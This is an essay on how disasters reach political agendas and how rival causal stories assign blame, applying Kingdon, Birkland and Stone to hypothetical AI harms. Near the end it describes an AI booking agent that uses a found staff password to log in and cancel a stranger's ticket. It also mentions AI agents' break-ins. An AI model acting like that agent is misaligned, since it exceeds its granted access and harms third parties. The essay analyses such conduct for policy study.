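# How Competing Accounts of Cause Shape Blame and Policy After a Disaster, and What They Would Do After an AI Catastrophe

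## When does a disaster become a political problem?

Agenda setting is the branch of political science that studies how governments come to attend to some problems and neglect others. Disasters are among its standard cases because they can suddenly draw officials' attention to a new subject. What officials then do depends partly on what they think happened. An explosion at a chemical plant can be attributed to bad luck, a manager's negligence, sabotage or the habits of a whole industry, and the owners, insurers, unions and regulators usually have reasons to prefer different explanations. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued that the explanation that prevails determines who is blamed and which remedy a government chooses. The argument also applies to a disaster in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part, where those who might be blamed would include the company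 that built the system, the business that deployed it and the person using it.

That contest over cause matters to policy only if officials take the disaster up, and most harms never get so far.

### Conditions and problems

A political agenda is the list of subjects to which officials are paying "some serious attention" at a given time. The definition comes from political scientist John Kingdon's influential 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, as quoted in *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter. The list is short because attention is scarce, which Landry Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) attributes to limited staff time and money, competing and urgent demands, political disagreement and outside shocks. Governments do not attend to a problem simply because people think it important, a point Cairney and Zahariadis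 (2016) treat as the basic insight of the literature.

Much of what harms people is what policy scholars call a condition, a state of affairs that people dislike but put up with. It becomes a problem when enough of them come to think that government should do something about it. The Open University's *Summary*, a course text, gives the example of homelessness. People who see it as a matter of individual choice or misfortune are unlikely to call for public action, however many are sleeping outside. Tobacco went from a condition to a problem over about five decades, though smoking was killing people throughout. Cairney and Zahariadis list the ways governments have understood it: a popular product that brought jobs and tax revenue, a harmful substance that adults were free to use, a danger to the public that called for regulation, and part of an epidemic.

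Political scientists call such a description, once it is accepted, a problem definition. It covers what is wrong, how serious it is, who caused it and whether government can act on it, and people dispute each part. *Problem Definition and Policy Agendas*, a textbook chapter, imagines a government that faces record crime figures and whose ministers reply that citizens are merely reporting more crime than before. That dispute is about whether the problem exists at all. Even when everyone accepts the figures, the chapter adds, politicians will still disagree about the underlying causes and therefore about the right policy.

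Signé describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement in which the same actors control both how people understand an issue and who gets heard on it. Under a monopoly, a harm can remain a condition rather than a political problem for decades. The arrangement breaks down when newcomers gain access to the places where officials make decisions, and a disaster can let them in.

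### Three streams and a window

Kingdon used a model of three streams to explain why a condition becomes a problem in one year and not another. The streams run through government at the same time and largely independently of each other. The oil spill from the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran onto a reef off Alaska in March 1989, illustrates all three.

In Kingdon's account, the problem stream consists of whatever persuades officials that something is wrong. Often this is a statistic, which he called an indicator, or feedback on an existing programme. Sometimes these are not enough, and it takes an event as well. Tankers had long leaked oil, but the *Exxon Valdez* spill tied the problem to a particular ship, date and coastline.

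The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists write, cost and revise, whether or not anybody is asking for them. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for years without agreeing on a comprehensive law, so drafts already existed when the tanker struck. Solutions are often developed in this way, before there is a pressing problem to apply them to.

The politics stream consists of elections and party balance, pressure from interest groups, and what politicians take to be the national mood. Television strongly influenced this stream after the Alaska oil spill. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that broadcasters could by then send pictures of oiled wildlife from Alaska in real time. He doubts that the same spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, and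 he thinks it would also have shocked people less had it hit an already industrial shore.

A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, but someone still has to use it. Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates, officials or academics who attach a proposal they already have to the current problem. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) credits the spill with breaking a lengthy deadlock in Congress.

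The opportunity for policy change after a disaster is temporary. In 1972 Anthony Downs described how public concern usually begins in "alarmed discovery" and declines as people learn what the solutions would cost. Birkland concludes that advocates of change have to attach their proposal to the event while the public is still alarmed. Their opponents have an easier job, since they need only delay the proceedings until discussion turns to costs.

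Attention also does not guarantee action. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the agenda, but new policy seldom follows. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when an issue is this contested, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem, partly to crowd out the other. Later scholars have built this gap between attention and action into Kingdon's model. Signé reports a version by Nicole Herweg and others with two windows, an agenda window in which a problem meets a proposal, and a decision window in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether the proposal passes.

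### Birkland's criteria for a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but also for symbols that caught on, such as the CAT scanner as a symbol of the rising cost of medicine, and for policymakers' personal experiences. In 1997 Birkland narrowed the term to events with a specific time and place, and gave criteria that researchers can check.

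The event has to be sudden, like an earthquake rather than a drought, so that no group can prepare its position in advance. Suddenness also lets those responsible argue that nobody could have foreseen the event, which shifts the blame from people to chance. DeLeo and colleagues take this point from Deborah Stone, who classified the causes people give for harms. The event also has to be relatively rare. Birkland's definition gives no reason for this, but the distinction between conditions and problems suggests that rarity matters because people get used to what happens every week.

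The next criterion is actual or potential harm. A near miss at a reactor qualifies without casualties if it reveals what could happen next time. This harm must fall on a definable geographical area or on a "community of interest", meaning people connected by something other than where they live, such as the passengers of one airline or the customers of one bank. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have no chance to settle the matter privately first.

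An event that meets every criterion is still only a *potential* focusing event. Birkland says nobody can know how much focal power it has until its effects appear, and he has looked for those effects in the two years after the event. This limits the theory, because the criteria narrow the field of candidates but we can tell only in retrospect which of them changed the agenda.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded the size of each event, using figures such as the number of deaths or the value of the damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured the change in the size of the agenda around it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their policy domain,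 the circle of officials, experts and groups who deal with the subject. These events can also stir interest groups into action, with some trying to expand the issue to a wider audience and others trying to contain it.

The effects depended on the size of the event, but they also varied considerably with its type and with how the people concerned with the issue had organised themselves. An oil spill sets a company against established environmental organisations, both with staff in Washington who can be at a hearing within days. Hurricane victims have no company to accuse, and mostly have no association until after the storm. Signé's summary of the 1998 article lists three things that change how much effect an event can have: how much public interest already exists, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident reopened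 the argument over nuclear power in Japan, the United States and Europe, and Birkland notes that different countries drew different conclusions from it.

The claim about "most focusing events" is in some tension with DeLeo and colleagues' reading of the same work, in which many disasters fail to produce any robust mobilisation. The two claims probably use different thresholds. Specialists in a domain will nearly always spend a few months on a new earthquake, but governments explore a change of policy because of one much less often. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, which found that a single event seldom opens a policy window by itself, and that windows open as experience of similar events accumulates.

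A second limit matters more for the question of blame. Birkland measured how much people talked but, by his own later account, did not study what they said. His figures can show that Congress spent more time on tankers after a spill, but not whether members blamed the captain, the company or the design of the hull. In 2019 he went further and called his original theory "rather mechanistic". He had assumed that an event with a clear time and place also had a fairly clear meaning, and that it would teach governments about the real problem behind it. He now argues that a large event becomes a symbol, which participants fill with whatever meaning serves their goals. In his view, a disaster can still break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend.

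### COVID-19 and the slow disaster

DeLeo and colleagues found that the COVID-19 pandemic fitted the 1997 criteria for a focusing event poorly, although many commentators and academics called it one in 2020. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, at least for American policymakers. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, the first American case came on January 20, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. The pandemic was also global rather than confined to one place or community. And the public learned of it later than officials did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure on January 7, while widespread press coverage began only in February and March.

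COVID-19 still dominated the agenda in Congress and the press. Researchers counted the entries in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in Congress, and the stories in the *New York Times* that mentioned COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine influenza or Ebola in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They then modelled those counts against the number of human cases. A one-standard-deviation rise in COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. For SARS, the increases were 16% and 32%.

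These figures rest on nine months of the pandemic and are easy to misread. One standard deviation was about 1.7 million cases for COVID-19 and about 685 for SARS, so the figures do not mean that Congress reacted more strongly to each case of COVID-19, and if anything it reacted far less. The percentages also appear to come straight from the model's coefficients. Coefficients in a negative binomial model, which is used for counts, are normally on a logarithmic scale, so the 0.706 for Congress would mean roughly a doubling. The classic definition still fits poorly, because the event that drew the most attention in the series met only about half of its criteria.

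Attention did lead to eleven federal laws by the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act. DeLeo and colleagues found that all of them paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and that none tried to prevent the next pandemic. They suggest that a long crisis keeps creating chances to pass laws but leaves little time to ask what caused it.

They propose asking how fast the signs of a problem build up and how long its effects last, instead of treating indicators and events as opposites. SARS built up fast and was soon over, like an ordinary focusing event. Avian influenza built up slowly over years, so officials could prepare, and they revised emergency structures and the liability rules for vaccines. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s built up slowly and were soon over, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. COVID-19 built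 up fast and lasted a long time. Cases rose so quickly that people stopped following individual ones and began responding to statistical milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death, as they would to events.

### Three kinds of AI harm

AI harms usually involve at least three parties. Suppose a laboratory, the *developer*, trains a language model. A travel agency, the *deployer*, builds the model into its website so that customers can change bookings by typing a request. A customer, the *user*, asks the assistant to move her flight to Friday, and it books the wrong Friday and charges her card. The developer's model may have misread the date, the agency may have let the assistant take payment without asking for confirmation, or the customer may have written something ambiguous. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a laboratory sells its own chatbot to the public. In the travel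 example, the customer will probably complain and pay the change fee, and the mistake is a condition that nobody would call a political problem.

Larger harms could reach the agenda by quite different routes. The table sets Birkland's criteria against three hypothetical cases.

| Criterion | A widely used model goes down for a day | Small errors add up over years | A developer discloses an AI agent's break-in months afterwards |
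|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | No | Yes, and the disclosure is sudden too |
| Relatively rare | Only if it is unusually long or wide | No | Less so with each new case |
| Harmful, or a sign of harm to come | Yes | Yes, but visible only in figures | Yes, and mostly as a warning |
| Falls on a definable place or group | Yes: deployers and their customers | Not until somebody counts the victims | Yes: the organisations broken into |
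| Officials and public learn together | Yes | There is no moment of learning | Perhaps, but the developer knew first |

The outage looks like the best candidate to become a political problem, though it may well not become one. The businesses that rely on the model are spread out, but they share an interest because they all stop at once. However, people already put up with interruptions to online services, and deployers who lose money can dispute their contracts before turning to legislators. The outage would also end quickly, as SARS did, and DeLeo and colleagues expect little learning from such events beyond adjustments to existing tools. An outage that stopped ambulance dispatch and killed people would be more likely to become a political problem, because it would harm people who have no contract to rely on and whom politicians would have good reason to hear.

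Thousands of wrong bookings, wrongly refused insurance claims and small frauds may do far more damage in total than a sudden disaster, but they give a hearing no single event to address. They can draw attention only through an indicator, which somebody has to collect and defend against the objection that people are only reporting more. Signé reports a study by Daniel Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media leads congressional attention when the discussion concerns economics, but not when it concerns ethics. A count of lost wages would therefore probably draw more of Congress's attention than a count of unfair decisions. If the errors multiplied quickly enough, or the total passed some round number, the COVID-19 result suggests that the press and Congress could start to treat the series as a single event.

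The late disclosure is the hardest case to fit to the definition. It has already happened with some of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Birkland's last criterion concerns policymakers and the public, but here the developer may know before either, and can spend the interval repairing the fault, taking legal advice and deciding how to describe what happened. Signé cites work by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues, who call the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research. Such a company already has the organisation that hurricane victims lack, and a delay also gives it time to prepare.

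But when the news comes out late, the break-in is already over and perhaps fixed, so people are alarmed to learn that somebody knew about it and said nothing. A developer that had prepared to answer questions about its security may find that most of the questions are about its silence.

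## What kinds of cause can a disaster be given?

Whether a developer knew of a break-in and said nothing is partly a question about cause. A break-in looks like bad luck if nobody could have foreseen it, but more like somebody's choice if it followed an ignored warning. Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) gave political scientists a standard way to sort such explanations.

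Stone distinguished conditions from problems. A difficulty becomes political, she argued, once people stop attributing it to nature, accident or fate and see it as something that human beings caused and could change. Her main claim is that the facts alone do not settle which way people see it. Political actors compose a story that attributes the harm to somebody's conduct, and they use that story to claim the right to stop the harm with government power. The story is partly empirical, because it describes how one group's conduct harms another, and partly moral, because it blames the group that did the harm. *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts* (Toshkov and Mazepus, 2026) likewise holds that causal judgments both help people predict what others will do and serve as the basis for blame.

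Stone thought people expect different kinds of explanation from nature and from society. We understand a storm once we know that a cold front met a warm one, but we understand a war only when we know what somebody wanted. This matters in politics because we can bribe, flatter or threaten things that have purposes, but can only limit the damage done by things that have none. She mentioned people who dance for rain or sweet-talk their computers as examples of confusing the two.

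### Stone's four types

Her classification depends on whether the action was purposeful or unguided, and on whether anyone intended the result.

| | Result intended | Result not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful action | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, conspiracies, programmes that work as planned | Inadvertent cause: unforeseen side effects, neglect, carelessness, omission |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: machines, trained animals, brainwashed people | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run out of control |

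An accidental cause has no purpose behind it and no intended result. Examples include floods, earthquakes, a car that careens off the road by itself, and a hospital scanner that crushes its patient. Stone considered it wrong to call these events actions, since they are only occurrences. Victims may receive relief money, but nobody has a reason to accuse anyone. In her view, much of the politics of cause therefore consists of attempts to move a harm out of this category or keep it there.

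An intentional cause is an action someone took to bring about the result. If people like the result, they call it a success, which is why her table includes programmes that work. If they do not, the story has oppressors and victims, and often a conspiracy in which the culprits hid what they were doing.

An inadvertent cause is a deliberate action with a result that nobody wanted, such as a well-meant policy with a bad side effect. Stone also included ignorance, as when people fall ill because they do not know how their diet harms them, and she called this explanation a mild, liberal way of blaming the victim. In the harsher conservative version the cause is intentional, because the poor are said to have compared wages with welfare and chosen welfare. In practice the types do not divide so neatly by party. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of how two newspapers covered the disease, found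 that after the vaccine arrived the papers first treated measles as an accident of nature. They later blamed people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without seeing the effect, and finally people who deliberately spread misinformation. Both papers gave all of these explanations, although their politics differed.

Mechanical causes are the least intuitive. They include things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences", as Stone writes in a line quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*. Someone intends the result but acts through a thing or person that does not exercise its own will. The textbook applies the idea to officials who follow the letter of a policy instead of using their discretion. In such cases, people argue about how much control the person giving the orders had.

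According to Stone, a party accused of causing harm does best if people accept that it was an accident. The next best option is to blame someone else, which is riskier because whoever is blamed will fight back. Claiming that the harm was an unforeseen side effect is worse, and admitting carelessness is worse still. In August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres, most of them on Ford Explorers, after crashes that allegedly killed 149 people. *Consumers Perception of Blame* reports that Firestone's chief executive said that "to say this is just a tire problem is not right". Ford insisted that the tyres were the problem, as Stone's theory would predict.

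### The political work of a causal story

The basic function of a causal story is to show that people could have controlled the harm. Stone listed several other functions. A story can defend or challenge the existing social order. It can assign responsibility, so that somebody has to stop or change an activity, compensate the victims or face punishment. It can also give particular people the authority to fix the problem, or create alliances between people who turn out to be victims of the same culprit. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) quotes Stone's later summary that conflicts over causal stories are "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility".

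Suppose a chemical plant explodes. If the public accepts that a tired worker opened the wrong valve, the company dismisses him, its managers retrain the others, and the plant goes on much as before. If people instead believe that managers had put off maintenance for years, outside inspectors and engineers can claim the right to run the repairs. The workers and neighbours, who may have spent those years arguing about noise and jobs, now have a common case against the company.

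The Narrative Policy Framework, a related body of research, studies policy stories through their characters. *One Health in the public mind*, which examines how the public explains diseases that pass from animals to people, treats villains and victims as the causal story, and heroes and solutions as the preferred way forward. The heroes resemble the people Stone called fixers. According to the study, scholars have done little to work out how causal stories relate to problem definitions.

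Some large-scale evidence suggests that politicians choose this kind of language on purpose. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2025) used a trained classifier to find claims of merit and blame in four million tweets by members of Congress between 2012 and 2023. Such claims became much more common after the 2016 presidential election. The paper attributes the rise to rhetorical strategy, because changes in who was tweeting or in the topics discussed did not explain it. The balance between merit and blame depended mainly on whether a member's side held power. Few of these tweets can have been about disasters, but the result supports Stone's picture of cause as something politicians choose to talk about.

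### When everyone is to blame

Some explanations involve too many people to fit any of the four types. Stone called these complex causes and described three forms.

A complex-systems explanation holds that some technologies have so many interacting parts that nobody can anticipate every failure. This idea draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in chemical plants and reactors. An institutional explanation traces the harm to the settled habits of large organisations. For example, the armed services, contractors and congressional committees all gain when the military buys the most expensive weapon. A historical explanation holds that a social pattern persists because the people who could change it benefit from it and the people it harms do not believe it can change.

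When a cause is complex, nobody controls the whole of it. Since we usually hold people responsible only for what they could control, Stone concluded that complex causes work in politics much as accidents do, with no one having to answer for the outcome even though everyone played a part. They also give reformers no obvious place to start. She saw this as a source of lasting tension between social scientists, who like complex explanations, and politicians, who look for someone to act against.

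Computer scientists have quantified the same dilution of responsibility. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) credits Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern with the foundational work, published in 2004. They define an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that actor did. Suppose eleven people vote on a motion. If it passes by 6 to 5, any of the six could have stopped it, so k is 0 and each of them bears full responsibility. If it passes by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter's share falls to 1/6, which a newspaper would find hard to report as blame.

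Complex causes can still lead to action, though. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine attributed most harmful medical errors to the way hospitals were organised, and warned that a culture of blame deterred doctors from reporting mistakes. Hospitals and Congress acted on these findings. One reason is probably that a hospital's managers control most of the system that needs changing, which the managers of a whole industry do not.

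### Accident, negligence, intent and system failure

People arguing about a real disaster seldom use Stone's terms. Their usual labels correspond to hers only roughly.

| Everyday label | Nearest type | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Accidental | The word also covers most car crashes, in which somebody was driving on purpose |
| Negligence | Inadvertent | The same category holds side effects that no one could have foreseen |
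| Intent | Intentional | Some intended harms are justified, and some people act through others |
| System failure | Complex cause, outside the table | People often mean that somebody designed or ran the system badly, which is negligence |

An intended harm does not always bring blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) describe an inquest into the death of a barrister shot by police marksmen. The inquest found that the marksmen had caused his death but were not legally responsible, because they had acted in reasonable defence of themselves or others. The officers meant to shoot him, so the case belongs with intentional causes, but the table has no place for the justification.

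Negligence is harder, because in law it depends on whether the person took reasonable care given what they knew or should have known, not on what they wanted. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) discusses the case of Baby P, a child who died after continuous neglect and abuse that social workers and an examining doctor had missed. In the formal theory, an actor's blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible. Suppose the doctor thought there was a 10% chance of abuse, and that if there was abuse, his report would decide whether the child was rescued. His degree of blame would be 0.1. If a competent doctor would have put the chance at 70%, his degree of blame based on what he should have known would be 0.7. In Stone's table, he would be an inadvertent cause either way.

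The same workplace injury can be blamed on carelessness or on intent. In Stone's description, management says that workers know the dangers but leave off their protective gear because the job goes faster without it. Unions reply that managers also know the dangers but fail to maintain the machines or supply the gear. Both are stories of carelessness. More radical union members say that managers knowingly save on safety to increase profits, which Stone says makes the cause intentional. The three accounts differ over who knew about the danger and why they did nothing.

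Ford's 1973 calculation is probably the best-known example of a knowingly accepted risk. Two employees estimated that preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over would cost about $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They expected the repair to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued these benefits at $49.5 million, using a federal figure of about $200,000 for a life. American judges have a similar test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. On Ford's figures the burden was nearly three times the expected loss, so a court that applied the test mechanically would have excused the company.

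Readers reacted differently when *Mother Jones* magazine published the figures in 1977, in an article about the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Many took the calculation as proof that Ford had decided to let people burn. The document was about rollovers across the whole American fleet, but this made little difference to the story. Newspaper coverage increasingly focused on the burned victims and on a company that showed no remorse. In 1978 an Indiana grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto, and a trial jury acquitted the company in 1980.

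Ford did not want anyone to die, so on a strict reading of Stone's table the cause was inadvertent. But a company that has estimated the number of deaths cannot call them unforeseen. The table would need to account for what the actor knew to separate an innocent side effect from negligence and from a risk that somebody knowingly accepted. Without that, most of the argument after an industrial disaster falls within the inadvertent category or on its border with intent.

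### How road deaths changed category

In 1899 a taxi hit and killed Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York, making him the first person recorded as killed by a car in the United States. Within 25 years cars were the country's leading cause of accidental death. For decades most safety campaigns, partly funded by car makers and insurers, taught people that bad driving caused crashes. Stone would call this an inadvertent cause. The remedy was to educate and police drivers, so car design was largely left to the manufacturers.

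The alternative came from people who studied injuries instead of crashes. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash in 1917, spent years examining why some people lived through falls and collisions that killed others. Researchers who followed him described two collisions, first of the car with something outside it, and a moment later of the passengers with the inside of the car. A driver may well be to blame for the first, but whether he dies in the second can depend on a rigid steering column, a metal dashboard or a door that flies open. A reformer could therefore concede that drivers were careless and still hold manufacturers responsible for many deaths.

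Ralph Nader made that argument to a mass audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), writing that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars but chose to spend the money on styling. Stone used the book as an example of how causal stories change. Road deaths blamed on mechanical failure would count as accidental, and those blamed on reckless drivers as inadvertent. Nader blamed decisions by the companies, which Stone classed as intent. Given the problem with Ford, "intent" seems slightly too strong, because Nader mostly argued that the companies had accepted deaths they could have prevented.

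General Motors unintentionally helped Ralph Nader by hiring private detectives to investigate him, for which its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. In September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The act defined safety to include protecting people from injury in a crash as well as avoiding crashes, so it covered the "second collision", when occupants hit the inside of the car. The first head of the new federal safety agency was William Haddon, a doctor who had long argued for studying road injuries like an epidemic. He is a good example of someone put in charge of fixing a problem because of how its cause had been explained.

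It is hard to say how much the new story achieved by itself, because road deaths were rising, the president had a large majority in Congress, and the detectives had embarrassed the industry at a convenient moment. Part of the story was questionable. Nader's opening chapter claimed that the rear suspension of General Motors' Corvair could make drivers lose control, but federal tests published in 1972 found that the car handled about as well as comparable cars. Warnement quotes a passage from Stone saying that causal theories in politics are "neither right nor wrong". The Corvair tests suggest that this is true of only some causal claims. Tests can measure how a car corners, but not whether a death was "really" the fault of the driver or the manufacturer, and people may accept a story before anyone runs the tests.

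The unsafe car did not permanently replace the bad driver as an explanation for road deaths. In *The Culture of Public Problems*, Gusfield examined how drink-driving became an accepted one. He distinguished causal responsibility, a belief about what caused the harm, from political responsibility, the duty to do something about it. A drunk driver may have caused a crash, for example, while the duty to prevent the next one could fall on bar owners, road engineers, car makers or the town that ran no late buses. Gusfield also wrote that people "own" a public problem when others accept their right to define it. Ownership of road deaths had passed in part from the industry's safety campaigns to Haddon's agency, though both still offered their own explanations.

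### Where a machine belongs

Machines appear in two places in Stone's table. A landmine that explodes under a soldier is a mechanical cause because it does what its makers planned. The scanner that crushes a patient is an accidental cause, since nobody planned for it to do that. The distinction depends on whether the machine worked as planned, which can be disputed. In 2018 Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming missile. Maricopa Community Colleges lists this as a mechanical error, while noting that a human mistake caused the alert and that officials blamed the late correction on a flaw in the alert system. By Stone's definitions, a careless employee is an inadvertent cause and an alert system that breaks down is an accidental one. If the system had no way to cancel an alert because nobody had asked for one, its designers were careless and the cause is again inadvertent.

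An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and works out the steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Suppose a customer asks the travel agency's assistant for a seat on a full Friday flight. The assistant finds a staff password in a file, logs into the booking system and cancels a stranger's ticket to free a seat.

The accident label suits both the developer and the agency, but it is odd to call the action unguided when nothing broke and each step brought the customer closer to her seat. The mechanical type fits half of what happened, because somebody intended the new booking but nobody intended the stranger to lose his. Stone's definition does mention things that humans have "trained", and developers train their models, but mostly by rewarding good results and leaving the model to find a way of getting them. In this case the customer named the goal, and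 no person chose how to reach it.

The remaining possibility is purposeful action, which raises the question of whose action it is. If it is the agency's decision to connect the assistant to its booking system, or the developer's decision to sell a model that behaves this way, the cause is inadvertent. This is the best fit in Stone's original table because it keeps people at the centre. It also brings back all the difficulties of negligence, starting with the question of what the developer knew.

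Finally, we could treat the assistant as the one who acted, in which case it cancelled the ticket on purpose. Stone gives the example of a foolish person who sweet-talks a computer, but polite instructions in plain English are now the normal way to control one. Her test is that influence works on purposeful things, and by that test an agent has moved some way from nature towards society. The test can mislead, because a thermostat also responds to what we do to it. But an agent responds to reasons stated in words, and can change its whole plan when the customer adds that nobody else should lose a seat.

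Researchers have tried to measure whether such a system acts intentionally. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* uses a simple definition from earlier AI research, in which an intention is a set of states that the agent is trying to reach. The method compares the agent's behaviour with every other way it could have behaved in the same situation. Suppose the most harmful possible assistant would cancel a stranger's ticket with a probability of 0.9 and the most careful one with a probability of 0. The difference, 0.9, is the scope of agency, which measures how far the assistant's behaviour could affect the outcome. If the real assistant cancels a ticket with a probability of 0.8, it has gone 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the way to the most harmful behaviour, which is evidence of intention. If the probability is 0.05, it has gone only about 6% of the way, and the cancellation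 looks like an accident.

A high figure does not show whether the cancellation was an aim or a side effect, because an assistant that only wants the seat would cancel the ticket just as reliably. The researchers therefore also examine altered versions of the situation. They could offer the assistant an empty seat and see whether it still cancels the stranger's booking. It presumably would not, and the cancellation would then look like a means to the seat, chosen but not wanted for its own sake.

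These measurements don't settle whether it makes sense to blame the software, which cannot pay compensation or go to prison. They may matter more for the people involved, because a developer can run the same tests before it releases the model. Suppose it finds that the assistant takes somebody else's seat in 3 out of 100 trials, and it sells the assistant anyway. If customers then ask for a million seats on full flights, the developer should expect about 30,000 cancelled tickets. It could truthfully say that it had not wanted any of them, but Ford could have said the same about the fires.

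## Why does one account of a disaster win over the others?

Ford had a defensible account of the Pinto fires, and a jury acquitted the company, but many people still believed it had chosen to let its customers burn. Political scientists have tried to explain why one account beats another, though they have mostly studied accused ministers rather than companies.

In a widely used theory from their 2009 article *Crisis Exploitation*, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe the aftermath of a disaster as a framing contest. Framing an event means emphasizing some parts of it so that people notice one problem, cause and remedy and overlook others. Leaders and their critics both do this, with the leaders' careers and existing policies at stake.

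### Three postures

Suppose a commuter train derails and kills nine passengers. Before people argue about signals or rails, they argue about how much the derailment matters. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe three positions. In the first, denial, the transport minister calls the derailment a tragic but isolated event on a network that carries millions of people safely, and sees no reason to change anything. In the second, he agrees that it is grave but defends the existing order by blaming an outside threat, such as vandals, and asking the public to support the railway and the people who run it. In the third, the opposition attacks that order, calling the derailment proof that years of cuts have made the railways dangerous and demanding a new policy and a new minister.

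Leaders, like the opposition, can use a crisis to push for change. Engler's *To blame or not to blame?* describes a leader who accepts some responsibility and changes policies that were already failing. This is presumably easiest for a leader who took office recently.

If denial succeeds and people agree that there was no crisis, no blame game starts (Resodihardjo, 2023, *Blame Games*). Denial is hard to sustain when pictures of a wreck lead the news, but many events are more ambiguous, and people have to be persuaded that they were crises at all.

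Engler and his students at Leiden University applied the three postures to twenty local crises in the Netherlands, including riots, fires and alarm over returning sex offenders. In most cases the mayor blamed an outside cause, drew some criticism and kept the job, and a few mayors also got a policy change they wanted. These cases are limited evidence that blaming outsiders works, because most of the mayors did the same thing, which leaves few others to compare them with, and a riot has obvious outsiders to blame. Dutch mayors are also appointed, so voters cannot remove them directly.

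### Foreseeing and controlling

Once people accept that an event is serious, they argue about its cause. The claims that matter most are that somebody could have seen it coming and that somebody could have prevented it. Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008) observe in *Governing after crisis* that leaders have relatively little to explain when people think a crisis was unforeseeable and uncontrollable, but are in trouble when people think it was foreseeable and perhaps avoidable, or that the official response was poor.

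Leaders tend to blame a disaster on causes outside their control, such as the weather, foreign powers, world markets or another level of government. Their critics present it as a symptom of something the leaders had let go wrong. *From crisis to reform?* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) places these accounts at opposite ends of a range. The first protects the people in charge, and the second implies that they or their policies must change.

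Officials who show that they did not foresee a disaster, or that they could not have prevented it, often have to answer a new question, which makes it difficult to escape blame completely. If the government foresaw a flood that no affordable dyke could have held back, critics will ask why it did not evacuate people in time. If a cracked rail was easy to replace but nobody knew about it, they will ask why nobody had inspected it.

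The claim that "nobody could have known" also tends to weaken with time. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) write in *Conclusions*, the final chapter of the same book, that investigators almost always find earlier warnings, though these are often scattered and ambiguous. The argument then moves to what happened to the warnings. If they never reached the top, blame falls on the subordinates who failed to pass them on. If senior people received them and did nothing, the affair can become a full political crisis. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 took a middle course. It blamed "a failure of imagination", and then showed that this failure had deep institutional causes. Because blame depends on who received the warnings, senior people unfortunately have a reason to avoid being told about risks.

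An account that blames an outside cause also has to fit the evidence. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA while signs pointed to Islamist militants. Its opponents accused it of misleading the public, and the governing party lost the election three days after the attack. Both accounts blamed an outside threat, and the government might well have survived the bombing politically, but its explanation did it more harm.

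### Whose failure was it?

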